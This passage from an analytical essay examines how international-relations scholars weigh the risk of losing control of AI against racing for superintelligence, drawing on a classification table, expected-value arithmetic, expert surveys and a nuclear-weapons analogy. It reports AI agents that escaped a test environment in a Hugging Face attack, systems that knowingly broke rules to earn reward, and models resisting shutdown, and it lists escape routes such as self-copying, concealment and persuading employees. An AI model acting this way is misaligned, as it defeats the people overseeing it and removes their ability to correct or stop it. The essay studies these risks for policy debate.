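|---|---|---|---|
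| Absent | Mearsheimer, Athens lecture, 2026 | Offensive realism | Thinks nothing today is likely to match the effect of nuclear weapons |
| Absent | US-China Commission, first recommendation, 2024 | Primacy | A "Manhattan Project-like program", with no conditions on human control |
| Absent | Kreps, 2025 | Defensive realism | AGI is "not an artificial person" (p. 6) |
| Set aside | Fearon, 2025 | Defensive realism | No "considered views" on AI that acts for itself (p. 22) |
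| Set aside | Mueller, 2025 | Defensive realism | AI starting wars by itself "seems unlikely and avoidable" in the near term (p. 33) |
| Set aside | Ferguson, 2026 | Classical realism | Fears "an alien intelligence" but proposes non-proliferation |
| Set aside | Lonergan and Jensen, after July 2025 | Restraint | Cite a warning about alignment without taking a side |
| Set aside | Dodge and Hochberg, 2026 | Primacy | AI is developing "a mind of their own", but America should hurry |
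| Outweighed | Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Primacy | "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" |
| Outweighed | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Democratic lead | A two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety", so America needs a longer one |
| Changes the conclusion | Deudney and Singh, 2024 | Internationalism | Superintelligence would have powers people ascribe to "gods and God" |
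| Changes the conclusion | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | Balance-of-power realism | Racing despite the danger is "global Russian roulette" |
| Changes the conclusion | Brundage, 2025 | Internationalism | "we do not yet know how to understand or control them reliably" (p. 10) |
| Changes the conclusion | Rendall and colleagues, 2026 | Defensive realism | Analysis that ignores loss of control is "drastically incomplete" |

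An author's school doesn't reliably predict their level in the table. Realists appear at both ends, and defensive realists appear at three of the four levels. Rendall's group and Kreps both start from Jervis's security dilemma, but Kreps wants to reach AGI sooner and Rendall's group wants to avoid a race.

Writers who accept the alignment argument and those who set it aside differ partly because they imagine different kinds of AI. Kreps describes AGI as a tool for prediction and planning that could warn leaders how a blockade or a round of sanctions might escalate. The failure she worries about is hallucination, where a model makes things up, and she wants armies to prepare for it much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. But a misaligned system could have its facts right and still pursue goals its users don't share. Leaders who relied on its forecasts in a crisis would be taking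 advice from a system whose goals they couldn't check.

### Can anyone reason about superintelligence?

The sharpest disagreement is between Fearon and Rendall's group. Fearon complains of "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He objects that if writers can credit AI with any power that physics allows, they can always come up with one that defeats a given defence. Since he doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, he would rather ask what it could *not* do. For example, it couldn't predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss.

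Rendall and colleagues think he is using this doubt to discount the threat. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine but were not improbable.

Fearon has the better method. The coin toss works against an opponent of any intelligence, so a government can use his list of limits. Rendall's group suggests instead that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That may be true, but it doesn't help a government plan.

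They also read too much into Fearon's remark. He uses the problem of definition to explain how he will approach nuclear deterrence. Earlier in the essay, he lists five security problems that AGI might cause. He takes a position on four and admits that he has no considered view on the fifth, AI with its own agency, which is not the same as calling it improbable.

But his limits don't help much with loss of control. To escape, an AI would need to copy itself, hide what it was doing, or talk an employee into helping. These things aren't hard to imagine, because people already do them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of their test environment although they were far from superintelligent. A scholar can therefore examine the danger without first defining superintelligence.

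The virus example is weaker than it looks, because people who had never heard of viruses still saw epidemics and so had good evidence of the danger without knowing its cause. Similarly, the better evidence in the paper by Rendall's group is that AI systems have knowingly broken rules to earn a reward, even though nobody fully understands why they pursue the goals they do.

Fearon's essay also contains an argument against racing that his critics could have used. He writes that if AI could do anything, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. If its powers are limited, a nuclear-armed country that comes second should still be fairly safe from conquest.

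A government that accepted all of this would still need a view on alignment. Suppose d, the badness of the rival's success, is 0.1 because nuclear deterrence works, the rival has a 50% chance of building superintelligence if the country holds back, and both countries have the same chance of losing control. The rough calculation then favors building first only if the chance of losing control is below about 9%. Fearon's essay gives good reasons for a low d, but no way to tell whether the chance of losing control is above or below 9%.

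### Five explanations

A theory in which only states act makes loss of control easy to overlook. This explanation fits Mearsheimer and, to some extent, Mueller, who asks how to stop one country attacking another's AI projects and mentions AI that starts wars by itself only in a footnote. The introduction to the volume from Perry World House and RAND has a section called "The Problem of Control", which is about deterring attacks and restraining the race. Rendall's group uses much the same theory but does consider loss of control, writing that a state with superintelligence could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence that escaped could put itself at the top. Tinnirello also recognised the danger in 2019 while applying Mearsheimer's theory.

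Doubts about timing seem to matter more. Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Mueller doesn't expect it before the 2030s, and thinks armies and economies will then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Among these three, those who expect AGI sooner give more weight to loss of control.

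Fearon doesn't fit this pattern, because he says his arguments don't depend critically on when AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner doesn't fit it either, because he expected AGI by about 2027 and still wanted America to race. Following AI research closely may make people both expect AGI sooner and worry about it more, in which case the timeline doesn't cause the worry.

People who distrust AI companies may see their warnings as advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. None of the 14 authors clearly reasons this way. The closest examples come from the national security officials and experts whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed. One complained that companies promise everything while their models "fail drastically" in security work, and another didn't think AGI was a useful idea for making policy.

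Rendall's group shares this distrust, and compares technology companies' talk of a race with China to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. But it still takes the danger from AI seriously, partly because many of the experts who warn of it don't work for the industry.

Funding may have influenced which questions the volume's scholars took up, since Fearon might not otherwise have written about AGI, but it doesn't seem to have determined their answers. RAND's AGI initiative, which helped commission the volume, lists donors known for supporting work on AI risk, including Jaan Tallinn, Longview and Open Philanthropy. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. A sceptic would expect such donors to like Brundage's essay, but Kreps, Fearon and Mueller wrote for the same volume, and they are at the two lowest levels.

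The last explanation is that people accept the alignment argument when it supports what they already think. Dodge and Hochberg, for example, treat models that resist being shut down as another difficulty for arms control, which they already oppose, rather than as a reason to slow down. Writers at the highest level may be doing something similar. If alignment turned out to be easy, Rendall's group would still oppose a race because America might lose it or start a war, and Deudney and Singh would still worry about whoever owned the superintelligence. Nobody in the table who favours primacy or a democratic lead changes their conclusion because of loss of control.

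This explanation accounts for more of the table than the other four, but Fearon is an important exception. He thinks the fear of coming second is exaggerated, and the danger of losing control would have strengthened his case against racing, yet he left it out. He may have kept to the subject he knows best. That is reasonable for one scholar, but a government that takes most of its advice from deterrence experts will hear a lot about d and very little about p, its own chance of losing control.

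### How nuclear weapons became normal

Rendall had already studied nuclear weapons, which governments lived with even though many people recognised the danger to everyone. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), he asks why countries built them and still have them. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. Building on work by Nathan Sears, Rendall argues that two features of nuclear weapons prevented this.

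Timing was one reason international control of atomic energy failed after 1945, according to the summary *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted such control, but President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, governments had organised their defences around the bomb, and giving it up had become difficult and expensive.

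The other was that the bomb seemed to make major wars rarer while making the next one much worse. Suppose nuclear deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A president then faces about a 4% chance of nuclear war in a four-year term, but the chance over a century is 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, although most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as far off and didn't think they could do anything about it.

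He thinks AI might follow the same pattern. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one before, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. If each step has a 10% chance of being the last, a climber who cares only about expected profit will always take the next step. After ten steps, the chance that everyone is still alive is about 35%.

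Rendall doubts the common hope that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would stop being a danger once alignment was solved. In Rendall's view, alignment may be a long and messy process, and a solution might not last.

The comparison works best if AI advances in many small steps, so that people can get used to each new risk. An intelligence explosion might be a single step. AI is also harder to give up than the bomb, because hundreds of millions of people use it every day. But governments have more warning this time. Truman had to decide about international control after the bomb had been built, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

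### What surveys can and can't show

Nobody seems to have polled international relations scholars as a group about loss of control. *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), the March 2026 edition of the regular American poll of these scholars, covered the Iran war. Two surveys of related groups come closest, and both closed before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack.

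In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report on 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations collected between April and June. Of the 232 people who described their backgrounds, 28%, or about 65, worked in international relations or security studies. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up. Respondents raised loss of control as one of several ways military AI makes war between great powers more likely. Like Mueller, they were thinking mainly about conflict between states.

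More than 70% of the experts CFR surveyed thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that 70% called an accident "the most likely trigger for change". The full results don't support that wording, because a similar share expected a binding treaty to have the same effect.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked more directly about losing control of AI. Of its 111 survey respondents, 87% had worked for the US government. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

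Yet most respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next 50 years below 1%. They must think that people would usually survive a loss of control, or they had a milder loss of control in mind, such as that of the Hugging Face agents, which have already operated outside human control on a loose reading of the question. Either way, 33% would be far too high a value for p in the rough calculation, because it counts every loss of control as extinction.

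Only 56 people in the survey answered both how high the risk of an AI catastrophe is and how high a risk society should accept. About 34 of them (61%) put the risk at or above the highest level they thought acceptable. Nine of those 34 gave the same range for both answers, which leaves 25 who clearly thought the risk was too high.

The sample also leans towards people who already care about AI. The institute recruited through its professional networks, and its partner was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Even so, when respondents ranked threats to national security, 72% put hostile uses of AI in their top three, while only 39% included people gradually handing over control to AI. This resembles what Rendall found about nuclear war, in that people can think a danger is quite likely and still worry more about something else.

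### Before and after the summer of 2026

Some people and institutions wrote both before and after the incidents of mid-2026, so their positions can be compared. Amodei's moved the most. In May, Anthropic described a good future in which nobody delayed a model. In September, he asked the whole industry to slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, but he wanted democracies to slow only by as much as they are ahead.

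Two of Rendall's co-authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argued in 2025 against racing to AGI. The paper they wrote with Rendall in October 2026 reaches the same conclusion and cites the reports on Hugging Face as new evidence. Rendall's own view may have changed a little. When his article on nuclear weapons came out, he wrote that its lessons applied "possibly" to AI, but by October he and his co-authors thought no analysis was complete unless it considered loss of control.

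The tone at the Carnegie Endowment's American Statecraft Program became more urgent between 2025, when Chivvis asked how far America should go to stay ahead, and September 2026, when Prescott warned of a "fatal blunder". That may partly reflect the change of writer, and Prescott was reacting to a summit as well as to the incidents.

The American government's actions have changed more than its rhetoric. In January, the Pentagon put speed ahead of alignment. In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI, but two weeks later he signed the White House accord on safety teams and outside auditors. The accord is compatible with the Pentagon's position because its commitments are voluntary and no company has to slow down.

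Most of these people were already worried about AI, so it isn't surprising that the incidents made them more worried. A new essay by Fearon, Kreps or Mueller would be a better test of whether the incidents change minds, because all three wrote in 2025, when a scholar could still treat AI that breaks out of its limits as hypothetical.
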